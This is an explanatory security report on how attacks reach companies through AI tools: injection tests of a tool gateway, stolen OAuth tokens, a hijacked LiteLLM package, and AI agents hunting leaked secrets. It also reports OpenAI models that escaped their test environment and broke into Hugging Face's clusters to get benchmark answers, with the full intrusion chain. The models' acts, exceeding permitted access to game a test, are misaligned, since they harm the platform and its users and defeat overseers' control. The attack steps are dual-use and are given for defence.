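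Kodathala ran the eight attacks on 15 models, five times each, and counted a failure if a model attempted the dangerous call even once. Fable 5 never did, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash did in five of the eight scenarios. The gateway blocked every dangerous call and added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. As Kodathala acknowledges, the blocking follows almost automatically from the set-up, because the caller wasn't an owner and the rules reserved those tools for owners. The useful finding is that the protection didn't depend on which model was in use.

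The banking tasks are a better test of how much the gateway interferes with legitimate work. Here the main rule allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have benefited the attacker, including two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% for both models. If one failure lowered the rate by 20 percentage points, there were apparently only five such tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But any business that takes on new suppliers would have the same problem and would need a separate way to approve them.

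An agent that resists an injection may still fail to do its work. When the tasks contained attacks, Fable 5 resisted every attack but completed none of the users' tasks, with or without the gateway. An attacker might fail to steal the wholesaler's records but still stop the assistant from answering Marta.

A gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala found that the model bypassed the gateway by using the programs' built-in file, shell and web tools if those were left on. The remedy, familiar from cloud practice, is to give only the gateway the credentials for the payments database, so that any call that bypasses the gateway will fail.

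How much the identity check helps depends on who wrote the hostile text. In the GitLost demonstration, a stranger opened the issue, so limiting the agent to what that stranger could read would have kept it out of the private repository. Other agents already act with the permissions of the person they work for. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden text in Microsoft's code-management service that can make a coding agent reach sensitive data with a developer's permissions. Passing on the user's identity wouldn't prevent that, because the developer is allowed to see the data.

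The hostile invoice is a similar case. Marta is allowed to look up any supplier, so a check on her identity would approve the search for everyone's payments. Limiting lookups to the supplier she named, as under the least-agency rule, would block that search, but it would also stop her from asking which suppliers the company still has to pay this month. The wholesaler could answer that question with an ordinary database report that reaches her without passing through a model that reads invoices.

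## How does a breach at an AI supplier reach its customers?

The wholesaler's own developers built the invoice assistant, so the company can change the assistant's permissions whenever it likes. It has less control over AI products it buys. Suppose the sales team adds a supplier's chat agent to the company website. The agent answers buyers' questions and saves their details in Salesforce, the cloud service where the wholesaler keeps its customer records. The agent has to do this even when nobody in sales is logged in, so the supplier needs lasting access to the wholesaler's Salesforce account.

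### What the supplier keeps

The sales manager grants this access through OAuth:

1. The manager clicks "Connect" in the supplier's product and signs in on Salesforce's own page, with a password and a second factor. The supplier sees neither.
2. Salesforce lists the scopes that the product requests, and the manager approves them.
3. Salesforce gives the supplier an access token, which expires fairly soon, and a refresh token, which the supplier can exchange for new access tokens.
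4. The supplier stores the tokens in its own systems, along with those of its other customers.

Salesforce checks the second factor only when the manager signs in. After that, the supplier's token is enough to get in, so a thief who copies the supplier's stored tokens can enter many customers' accounts without a password. Suppliers of ordinary software hold tokens too, but AI products often need tokens that give broader access. For example, an assistant that answers questions from a company's email, files and customer records must be able to read all three.

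In Microsoft's cloud, a single credential held by a supplier can give access to the accounts of every customer that uses its app. Each customer has a tenant, its own separate area of the cloud. The supplier registers its app once, and Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, gives the app an identity in the tenant of each customer that consents. The app's credential, a secret or certificate, stays with the supplier's registration. As Fernando explains in *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know*, a leaked credential works in every tenant that consented, with whatever permissions that customer granted.

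On 15 October 2026, an attacker used the credential of a ConnectWise backup app to sign in to customers' Microsoft 365 tenants, a few seconds apart. The security company Huntress had confirmed 162 affected tenants by the following evening, according to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), and later raised the count to 173. The app isn't an AI product, but it has the kind of access that a company-wide AI assistant might request. It can read mailboxes, files and Teams data, and it can also write data, which it needs to do to restore backups. The app signs in as itself, so Microsoft had no user to ask for a second factor.

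### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. In August 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6395 used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to enter the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. That is an upper estimate of the victims Google knew about, not a count of those that lost data.

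The thieves used ordinary database queries to count each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and then to export large amounts of data. One of the queries Google published was for up to 10,000 support cases. Support cases are worth stealing because people sometimes paste passwords and keys into them when asking for technical help.

The group then searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analyzing data. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the group's main aim was to collect such credentials. Long-term AWS keys are easy to find because their identifiers start with AKIA. Google advised victims to run the same search on their own records and replace any credentials they found. It reported no instance of a key from a support case being used to access a cloud account.

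The thieves didn't have to trick Drift's model or find a flaw in Salesforce. They sent valid tokens, and Salesforce accepted them.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were also at risk, although Salesloft had indicated they were safe. Google found that the group had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, Google announced that it had revoked those tokens and advised all Drift customers to assume that every token stored in Drift or connected to it was stolen.

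### Gateways that hold keys for many models

A company can also lose its credentials through a supplier that never stores them, if the supplier's software runs on the company's own machines. Model gateways, which are programs that pass requests from a company's applications to several model providers, are an attractive target for this kind of attack. Ten applications that each use four providers may need 40 stored keys if they connect to the providers directly. A gateway reduces this to four provider keys, because the applications send their requests to a single address and the gateway adds the right key. The company can also replace a key without changing the applications. But anyone who breaks into the gateway can take all four keys.

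LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that developers can also use as a library inside their own programs. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that some developers have it without knowing, because agent frameworks such as DSPy and CrewAI install it automatically.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which Python developers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched a machine for cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Developers often store their model providers' API keys in these variables. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that looks official but doesn't belong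 to LiteLLM.

In the first version, the malicious code was in the gateway's server program. The second version also installed a type of file that Python can run every time it starts, so the theft could happen even if nobody used LiteLLM. Trend Micro reports that a bug in this version made the malware start copies of itself endlessly until machines crashed, which is how developers noticed it.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but a British health-service alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, gives 13:38 as the time PyPI quarantined them, about three hours after they appeared. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted both versions. A company deciding whether to replace its keys would be sensible to use the longest window.

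LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran as part of their automated build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier, and apparently used credentials stolen that way to publish the false versions of LiteLLM.

The attack put people at risk if they had let their tools install the newest version of LiteLLM. The gateway's official container image was unaffected because it pins its dependencies, meaning that it names the exact version of each package to install. LiteLLM's hosted service was also unaffected. A developer who had only installed an agent framework might therefore have lost every key on the machine, while a company running the gateway from the official image was safe. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) is only partly right to argue that a gateway installed to inspect AI traffic had itself become the way in. It also cites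 an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack exposed more than 2,500 organizations, but this figure counts exposure, not confirmed thefts.

### From an AI tool to a hosting company

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies, and one of its suppliers was Context.ai, which makes an AI tool. Around February 2026, Lumma Stealer, malware that steals saved logins, infected Context.ai. According to Trend Micro, attackers then used Context.ai's OAuth tokens for Google Workspace to get into Vercel's internal systems, where they could read the environment variables of some customers' projects.

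Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and said it affected a limited number of customers. It later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*. It also found a few breached customer accounts that seemed unrelated to Context.ai.

A company that hosts its shop on Vercel may never have heard of Context.ai. Its records would show no grant to Context.ai, because the grant was Vercel's. The company could do little about the risk from that supplier except limit what each password in the shop's environment variables gives access to.

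### AI agents that search for application secrets

If a supplier's developers publish its credentials by mistake, attackers can use them without having to break in. On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers using AI agents to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source security testing framework in which a language model plans an attack and runs the tools. A leaked key for a hosted model mainly gives a thief free use of the model, but an application's secret lets the thief sign in as the application and do whatever its permissions allow.

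Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that, from 28 October, attackers using a single IP address signed in to several organizations' tenants with application secrets that still worked. In one case, the attackers stole more credentials, copied data from storage accounts and from Key Vault, Azure's service for storing passwords and keys, and used the victim's Azure AI services. Microsoft found that this activity overlapped with a campaign that the security company Todyl had described a day earlier. Jones (2026) reports in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* that the campaign targeted clients of managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies.

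Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an agent searched GitHub, found an application's secret, signed in to Entra ID, and was copying data from Key Vault five minutes after it started searching. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong API version, and it corrected them in about 28 seconds. A conventional script could have retried faster, but only if its author had foreseen that error.

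GitGuardian sponsored the article, and one of its employees wrote it. The five minutes are measured from the start of the search, not from the leak, so they don't support the headline's claim that agents find secrets faster than companies can revoke them. The secret may have been public for years before the search, which would have given its owner plenty of time to revoke it. The timing is better evidence of how little time defenders have once an agent has found a working secret. The FBI has reported that some intrusions with ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

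ARTEX may also have contributed to the ConnectWise thefts. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the thefts to Storm-0940, a group it links to a government, and concludes that ARTEX sped up the attack.

### Limiting what a stolen token can open

The Drift case allows a rough comparison of broad and narrow grants. Each Drift Email token could open only the Google accounts that someone had connected to Drift, while a Salesforce token gave the thieves large parts of a company's customer records. The theft of the narrower email tokens led to fewer victims, though the thieves may also have been less interested in email.

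The wholesaler's chat agent has to create new contacts and perhaps look up existing ones. It probably doesn't need to read support cases, so the sales manager should refuse that scope if the supplier allows a choice. Many products offer only a single bundle of permissions, and some need broad access to work, such as a backup app that has to read mailboxes. Scopes also don't limit how much data can be read. The scope that lets an agent look up one contact at a time can also let a thief export all of them, so a company also needs limits or alerts for bulk exports. The Monday Brief's *Third-Party OAuth Tokens Have Become a Preferred Entry Point* recommends such alerts for every connected app.

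Fernando's article interviews Kelvin Tegelaar, who makes a tool for managing many companies' tenants in Microsoft's cloud. Tegelaar recommends that suppliers register a separate app there for each customer, so that a leak in one tenant stays in that tenant, though he admits that this takes extra engineering. The Drift thefts show that separate credentials aren't enough by themselves, since the group used tokens for hundreds of separate Salesforce accounts. If a supplier keeps all its customers' credentials in one database, a thief who copies the database gets them all. Separation does help when a single credential leaks, for instance through a file on GitHub.

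### Making a copied token useless

Most OAuth tokens work for whoever presents them. A service can bind a token to its holder by requiring requests to be signed with a private key kept on the holder's system, so a copied token is useless without the key. This would probably have stopped the Drift thieves if Salesloft had kept the key in hardware that can sign requests without revealing it, but it would have achieved little if the key had been stored next to the tokens. Binding also doesn't stop an intruder who works from inside the supplier's systems, and Google's agent identity has a similar limit.

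A simpler check is to accept a supplier's token only from the supplier's own network addresses. Google published 20 addresses linked to the Drift thefts. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and the other two belonged to the hosting companies DigitalOcean and AWS. A rule that allowed only Drift's own servers would presumably have blocked all 20. The ConnectWise sign-ins also came from a hosting company, whereas the app's normal traffic came from private addresses inside Azure.

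However, ConnectWise's customers couldn't have set such a rule. Microsoft's feature for setting one, Conditional Access, covers only apps that belong to a single tenant, which excludes an app that a supplier shares among its customers. Customers can watch the app's sign-ins or turn the app off. Microsoft could give them a better option by extending the feature to suppliers' apps.

### How short is short enough?

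Short lifetimes are the usual remedy for stolen credentials, but a short-lived access token does little good if the thief also has the refresh token. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds of token. For apps in Entra ID, Tegelaar recommends certificates that a program replaces automatically. His own tool uses certificates that last 30 days and replaces them every two weeks.

If the tool removes the old certificate at each replacement, somebody who steals one at a random moment has seven days on average to use it. The main run of ConnectWise sign-ins on 15 October took two hours and 21 minutes. The chance that a scheduled replacement every two weeks would have fallen within that time is:

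```
141 minutes ÷ (14 × 24 × 60 minutes) = 141 ÷ 20,160 = 0.7%
```

For the agent that reached Key Vault within five minutes, the chance would have been about 0.02%. Regular replacement will almost never interrupt an attack this fast, but it works against old credentials, such as a secret that a developer published two years ago and forgot. Microsoft's attackers depended on secrets that were still valid, so a company whose secrets expired after two weeks would have left them far fewer to find. Regular replacement might also have helped with a slow attack like the one on Context.ai, where about two months passed between the infection and Vercel's disclosure.

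### Revoking everything at once

Mass revocation is the fastest way to end an attack on many customers, because one company can act for all of them. Salesloft and Salesforce did this in a single day, which cut off every customer's connection between Drift and Salesforce, but they did it 12 days after the first known theft. The revocation covered only Salesforce, so the Drift Email tokens remained valid. A supplier needs a complete list of the tokens it holds, for every service, before it can revoke them all.

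Customers also need a list of the grants they have given suppliers, showing the data each grant covers, the employee responsible for it and how to turn it off. In Entra ID, an administrator can block an app by changing the setting "Enabled for users to sign-in?", but only if somebody knows the app is there. Companies also need a record of the packages their programs install, because a list of grants would not have covered LiteLLM, which was installed as a software package and had no OAuth grant.

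The credentials stolen through LiteLLM belonged to many different services, so nobody could revoke them centrally, and each affected company had to replace its own. GitGuardian's *Rotating 1,000 Service Account Passwords With Zero Outages* (2026) describes a team that replaced more than 1,000 credentials across more than 150 applications without an outage. The team planned the work in six stages, made an inventory before replacing the credentials in the last stage, and kept a way to undo each change. A company that doesn't start its inventory until the day of an attack will probably have to choose between leaving stolen keys active and breaking programs that it didn't know were using them.

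Revoking tokens also can't recover stolen data. After 20 August the Drift thieves could no longer use their tokens to enter Salesforce, but any AWS key in the support cases they had copied kept working until its owner replaced it. Before it connects a chat agent, the wholesaler can reduce this risk by searching its customer records for passwords and keys, replacing any it finds, and giving staff another way to send them.

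## How can an uploaded dataset or model take over the systems that process it?

Instead of giving a supplier lasting access to its accounts, a company can sometimes download an AI model and run it on its own machines, as the wholesaler might do with a ready-made model for sorting expenses. The program that opens the downloaded file usually has credentials, and several common file formats let the file's author control what that program does. Platforms that accept uploads from strangers face this problem every day. Martin Alderson, quoted by Willison (2026), observed that Hugging Face has countless interfaces that run untrusted models and code.

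### Why opening a file can run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is the best-known example of a file format that can run code when loaded. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. The instructions can tell Python to import a function by name and call it. This is normally used to rebuild objects such as dates and arrays, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. Python calls the function during loading, so a program that inspects a model only after loading it has already run the attacker's code.

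PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, saves weights with pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has loaded them by default in a restricted mode that permits only certain functions. This mode was optional in earlier versions, and in April 2025 the developers disclosed that a crafted file could bypass it in version 2.5.1 and earlier.

Scanning pickle files for dangerous functions isn't reliable either. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with deliberately damaged pickle files that the site's scanner hadn't flagged. Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so it would have run the attacker's code at the start of each file before reaching the damage.

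Model weights are useless without a program that arranges them into a working model, and the author of an unusual model can put that program in the same repository, where anyone can read it. Hugging Face's model library downloads and runs this code only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. A user who copies that setting from a tutorial may run the code without reading it.

Even configuration files, which are meant to hold only settings, can run code if their loader accepts templates. A template contains placeholders that a program fills in, so one line can describe twelve monthly files. Jinja2, a common template language for Python, evaluates the expression inside each placeholder. Unless the developers use its sandboxed mode, an expression can call Python's own functions.

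A data file can also do harm without running any code. HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, lets a file give the path of another file that holds its raw data, so a laboratory can, for example, keep a huge recording on a separate disk. When someone uploads an HDF5 file to a platform, that path refers to the platform's disk. The program that prepares a preview opens whatever file is at that path and shows its contents to the uploader as the first rows of the dataset.

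### From a dataset preview to a worker's secrets

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models used both an HDF5 path and a template to get into Hugging Face. The models had left their test environment and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described two ways of running code. But the HDF5 file had only read local files, according to the summary of the company's 27 July technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

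Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the models' actions, dating from 9 to 13 July. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 4,914 actions on the first two days, when the models were mostly preparing outside Hugging Face's systems, and another 7,677 on 11 July, when the models got in.

The models first tried to make a worker fetch cloud credentials from the metadata service. That failed because the loader only accepted web addresses on an approved list, according to Elastic, a security software company. The models then uploaded an HDF5 dataset that pointed to files on the worker's disk. The list didn't cover local paths, so the worker opened the files. The public preview API returned the worker's source code and environment variables, which included production credentials.

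Those credentials were useful even to a model that couldn't run code on the worker. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says one model got a copy of a worker's credential from another model and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

A loader that rejected any path outside the uploaded dataset would have stopped this step. If the worker's environment had contained no secrets, the models would still have obtained the source code, but not any credentials. A preview worker needs to read datasets and save results, but a separate service could supply each dataset and collect the output.

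Next, the models put a template in a configuration field that should have held a number. The loader evaluated it, which let the models run commands on the worker. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, according to OpenAI. The loader could have prevented this by first checking that the field contained only digits. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale suggests testing other loaders harmlessly by putting a simple sum in template brackets in a data field and checking that it comes back unsolved.

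### From one worker to the machine beneath it

The models now controlled programs inside pods, which are supposed to stay separate from the node they run on. But pods could reach the metadata service, so the models obtained the node's temporary credentials. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says they used the newer version of the service, which requires a separate token. That requirement helps when an attacker can only trick a program into sending a simple web request, but code running in the pod can request the token itself.

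OpenAI reports that one model could use the node's credentials to read the records of its own node and pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. The models gained more access by using the node's identity to request tokens for other service accounts. One of these accounts belonged to a storage driver, a program that connects disks to pods, and had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster.

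The models used the driver's permission to create a pod with the node's entire file system attached, which gave them root access to the node. Hatagale reports that the models repeated this on eleven nodes and set the pods to be recreated if someone deleted them.

Blocking pods from the metadata service would have kept the node's credentials out of reach. Hugging Face could also have removed the driver's permission to create pods across the cluster. An admission policy, a set of rules that Kubernetes applies to each new pod before starting it, could have rejected any pod configured to access the node's file system. However, OpenAI's report describes a model gaining root by entering a program that already had elevated rights, which an admission policy for new pods wouldn't have prevented.

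### One credential for many clusters

A Kubernetes cluster stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets. According to Hatagale, the models found a secret containing 136 keys, including the credential for an internal tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly used this credential for several clusters and assigned it to `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. The models used it to become administrators of two clusters within one second of each other. According to OpenAI, less than 13 hours passed between the first command on one worker and administrative access to several clusters.

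A separate credential for each cluster, limited to what the tool needed there, would have confined this theft to the cluster where it began. Hugging Face has since made that change. Deleting the malicious dataset or repairing the loader at this point would not have removed the models, because their access no longer depended on the worker.

The secrets also included a key for the company's private network (VPN) and the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. A thief with the signing key can keep making new tokens until the company replaces the key. Hatagale recommends storing signing keys in a service or hardware device that signs tokens without revealing the key.

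Another stolen credential gave the models write access to internal source code. On 13 July they opened a draft change that made the build system contact an outside address. Nobody merged the change into the company's software. A program that makes dataset previews doesn't need source-code or VPN credentials, so Hugging Face could have kept those credentials in a separate cluster.

### What the intruder took

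Hugging Face says the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the tests they were trying to pass. They also read records of search queries. According to noze, the models read an internal database but didn't change it, and network records rule out a bulk copy. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small web applications that users host on the site. Its published packages and container images were also clean.

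OpenAI's report adds that the models downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's messaging platform and several cloud environments. They also downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account and copied some private data into public repositories. Some of these files belong to CyberGym, a benchmark related to the test, so they may be part of the five datasets. OpenAI doesn't say which items on its list correspond to those on Hugging Face's.

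The accounts also differ on whether source code was changed. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits or branches, while OpenAI says the models modified a private repository on a branch that was later deleted. The review may have covered only what remained in the repositories, or only changes that reached the company's products.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer, told Fortune (2026) that the models made every destructive cloud API call with a "dry run" option, which checks whether a call would work without carrying it out. This also limited the harm. Hatagale adds that IAM denied every real attempt to change the cloud account. But the models did use the administrator rights they had gained to make changes inside Kubernetes. A criminal with the same access could presumably have deleted workloads or demanded a ransom.

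Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) notes that neither way into Hugging Face required a sophisticated exploit. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but a failed attempt takes an AI agent little time or effort. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders," as quoted by Willison. A company can no longer safely leave a minor flaw unfixed just because a human intruder would probably miss it.

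### Earlier escapes from shared machines

Researchers had taken a similar route through Hugging Face two years earlier. In April 2024 the cloud security company Wiz described how it uploaded a model in pickle format and asked Hugging Face's hosted service to run it. The model's code opened a command line in a pod. From there Wiz obtained the node's identity through the metadata service and read secrets that could have given it access to other customers' models. Wiz also found that code in a Space could overwrite customers' images in a shared container registry.

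Wiz recommended limiting access to the metadata service, and Hugging Face said it had fixed the problems. But Hugging Face's dataset workers could still reach the service in July 2026. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked that access for pods across the cluster only after the OpenAI intrusion. It may have fixed the service that Wiz tested without checking every other service that opened files uploaded by users.

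In May 2024, Wiz published its next study, on Replicate, a company that runs customers' models in containers. Wiz uploaded a container with its own code and found that the container shared a network connection with one of Replicate's. That connection led to a queue holding requests from many customers. Inserting commands into the connection could have let Wiz read other customers' prompts or change the answers they received. Replicate had put each model in its own container, but customers' data was not separated in the shared queue.

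SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, restricted network traffic with a helper program in each customer's pod. The helper exempted traffic from its own user account. In July 2024 Wiz reported that it had run a training job under that account, which let the job reach internal services that required no password. Through those services, Wiz gained administrator rights on the cluster and access to customers' credentials for other clouds. If SAP had enforced the network rules outside the pod, the job couldn't have bypassed them by using the helper's account.

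The three companies fixed the problems Wiz reported, and Wiz found no sign that anyone else had exploited them. All three cases depended on something around the container that the provider had connected or configured too loosely.

In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use a machine's graphics processors. When a container started, part of the toolkit ran with full privileges on the host but accepted settings from the container's image. A customer could use those settings to make that part load the customer's code. Wiz needed only a three-line build file to escape the container and gain control of the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in version 1.17.8.

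On a machine shared by several customers, that control could expose all their models and data, even if every role and network rule was configured correctly. Wiz therefore advised providers not to rely on containers alone. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine also gives them a separate kernel, so an attacker who escapes a container still has to escape the virtual machine. This makes an attack harder, though virtual machines have flaws too.

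### Building a worker for hostile files

Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, argues that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment. It therefore needs the controls that software companies use on build machines, which run code that developers submit. The main defences protect against different kinds of files:

| Defence | Pickle file with hostile code | Data file that points to a local path | Template that runs code |
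|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a format without instructions | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Loader that refuses local paths and templates | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Worker without secrets | Code runs but finds no keys | Preview reveals no keys | Code runs but finds no keys |
| No access to the metadata service | Code can't get the node's credentials | No effect | Code can't get the node's credentials |
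| No outbound connections | Code can't fetch commands | No effect | Code can't fetch commands |

The usual alternative to pickle is safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed. A safetensors file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, so the loader has no instructions to carry out. Old models need to be converted, which requires opening the original pickle file, preferably on a machine that holds no credentials or sensitive data.

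Safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. A repository can contain a clean safetensors file alongside malicious Python code that a user runs by turning on `trust_remote_code`. The format also can't show whether somebody poisoned the training data. And any loader can have bugs. OpenAI's models used a second HDF5 file to make one of Hugging Face's workers return part of its memory. A rule against outside paths might not have stopped this.

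A platform should therefore assume that some files will take over the worker that opens them. It can start a new worker for each dataset and destroy that worker afterwards. On the compromised machines at Hugging Face, the models' control program checked for new commands every five seconds, so a worker that lasted two minutes would have allowed about 24 checks. The attacker could upload another dataset and start again, but would lose any files or programs left on the old worker.

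Replacing the worker does little good if each new one receives the same long-term password. Instead, the worker could receive one link that opens a single dataset for a few minutes and another that lets it save a single preview. If an attacker used a hostile file to steal both links, they could only use them to read the dataset they had uploaded and spoil its preview.

An administrator can normally block pods from the metadata service by limiting its replies to one network hop, which is only far enough to reach programs on the node. Pods that use the node's network connection can get around this limit, so the administrator has to forbid that setting for workers that open untrusted files. Pods that need cloud access can still get it through their own service accounts.

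Restricting outbound traffic is harder than blocking known malicious sites. At Hugging Face, the models sent commands and results through public text-sharing sites and more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service for testing web requests. These sites had good reputations, as noze points out, so a filter that looks for suspicious domains would probably have let the traffic through. A rule that allows connections only to a short list of destinations would have blocked it.

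Even that rule would have needed care, because the models also passed commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face, which any worker allowed to contact Hugging Face could have used. With the two temporary links, the worker could connect only to the storage service and couldn't open anyone else's dataset there. Data could still leave through the preview, since the uploader has to be able to see it, but a worker with no secrets would have little to leak.

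These precautions take time and money. If a separate virtual machine added two seconds to each preview, a million previews would use about 23 extra days of machine time. A large company could afford that, but users would notice the two-second delay. Some datasets also have legitimate reasons to refer to files on other servers, and would stop working unless the platform fetched those files first.

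The wholesaler processes far fewer files, so the delay hardly matters. It can open each supplier's PDF in a temporary container without cloud credentials or internet access and keep only the extracted text, though any instruction hidden in an invoice's text would remain. For the expense model, it can download a safetensors version and refuse any code that comes with it. If only a pickle file is available, it can convert the weights on a separate machine.

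## Who can read or alter what a model depends on?

Besides using a malicious file, an attacker can interfere with a model through access to its storage. Anyone with read access to the wholesaler's buckets can copy its training data, the documents its assistant retrieves and the weights of its expense model, and anyone with write access can change what the next version of the model learns or what the assistant tells Marta tomorrow. Storage permissions therefore control a model's secrecy and behavior, though administrators tend to grant them as if they concerned only files.

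### Two early exposures

In July 2020, Microsoft researchers put a download link for some image-recognition models in a public GitHub repository. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives anyone who has the link access to Azure storage. The token's creator chooses which files it opens, what people can do with them and when it expires. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, this link opened the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. These files included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. Anyone with the link could also overwrite and delete files. After a renewal in October 2021, the link was due to expire in 2051.

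Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it within two days. That September, Microsoft (2023) said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Its scanner had already flagged the link, but the company had wrongly dismissed the alert as a false positive.

Azure had no record of the link to show an administrator, because a user's browser creates this type of token by signing it with the account's key. The storage account still looks private afterwards. To cancel one token, the owner has to replace the key, which breaks every other token signed with it. Microsoft recommends links that open only the necessary files and last an hour or less. An hour is too short for a public download, so Wiz's advice to keep shared files in a separate storage account fits this case better.

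In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open and control without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database. Wiz limited its queries, and its account doesn't establish whether anyone else had already accessed the database. A company that guards its documents can still expose them through its logs, which may record whatever users and retrieval systems put into a prompt.

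### How an index loses permissions

Retrieval can leak information to a company's own staff even when every bucket is closed to outsiders. The search service reads documents under its own role and copies their text into an index, which lacks the original files' permissions unless the developers copy those too. AWS therefore treats data authorization (which documents the assistant may use to answer someone) as a separate task from user authorization (whether that person may use the assistant).

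Suppose the index holds three documents. Marta and the finance director, Daniel, both ask, "Why did our costs rise in March?" The service scores each document's similarity to the question and passes the two highest-scoring documents to the model.

| Document | Similarity | Marta may read it | Daniel may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-review memo | 0.91 | No | Yes |
| Holm Timber's March invoice | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
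| Transport contract | 0.62 | Yes | Yes |

With a filter before retrieval, the application looks up the user's groups and sends them with the search, and the service searches only chunks labelled with one of those groups. Daniel's answer draws on the memo and the invoice, and Marta's on the invoice and the contract. Even a successful prompt injection can't make the model reveal the memo to Marta, because the memo isn't in its input. The application has to take the groups from Marta's sign-in, because if the model could supply them, instructions hidden in an invoice could make it search with Daniel's groups.

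With a filter on the answer, the model receives the memo and the invoice for both users. It might write, "Holm Timber raised its prices, and warehouse pay went up by 6%." The filter has to detect that half of this sentence came from a document Marta can't open. If it checks the model's citations, it fails when the model doesn't cite the memo. If it looks for the memo's wording, a paraphrase gets through. When it catches the leak, it may also withhold the part about Holm Timber, and Marta can tell from the refusal that there is something to find.

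The model may also have passed the memo's contents to a tool before it produced an answer to filter. *How a Single Prompt Bypassed Amazon Bedrock's Content Moderation* (gfuzzer, July 2026) describes a security test that got data out of a connected bucket past both Bedrock's moderation and a second filter that searched for text patterns. Answer filters are still useful for catching information such as bank details in documents the user is allowed to read.

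Developers can also have the service search everything and then remove forbidden documents before they reach the model. This protects the memo equally well, but Marta gets one result instead of two. The service can make up for that by fetching twenty candidates and keeping the best two she may read.

### When the labels go out of date

The labels in the index are copies of permissions, so they can be wrong even if the filter works. Suppose the service updates its index at 2 a.m. every night. At 9 a.m., a manager restricts the transport contract to directors. Marta can no longer open the file, but for the next 17 hours the assistant will still answer her questions from it.

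Changes to people's group membership are easier to handle than changes to documents. If the labels name groups and the application looks up a user's groups for each question, Daniel loses access to finance documents as soon as an administrator removes him from the finance group. If the labels name Daniel himself, he keeps access until the next label update.

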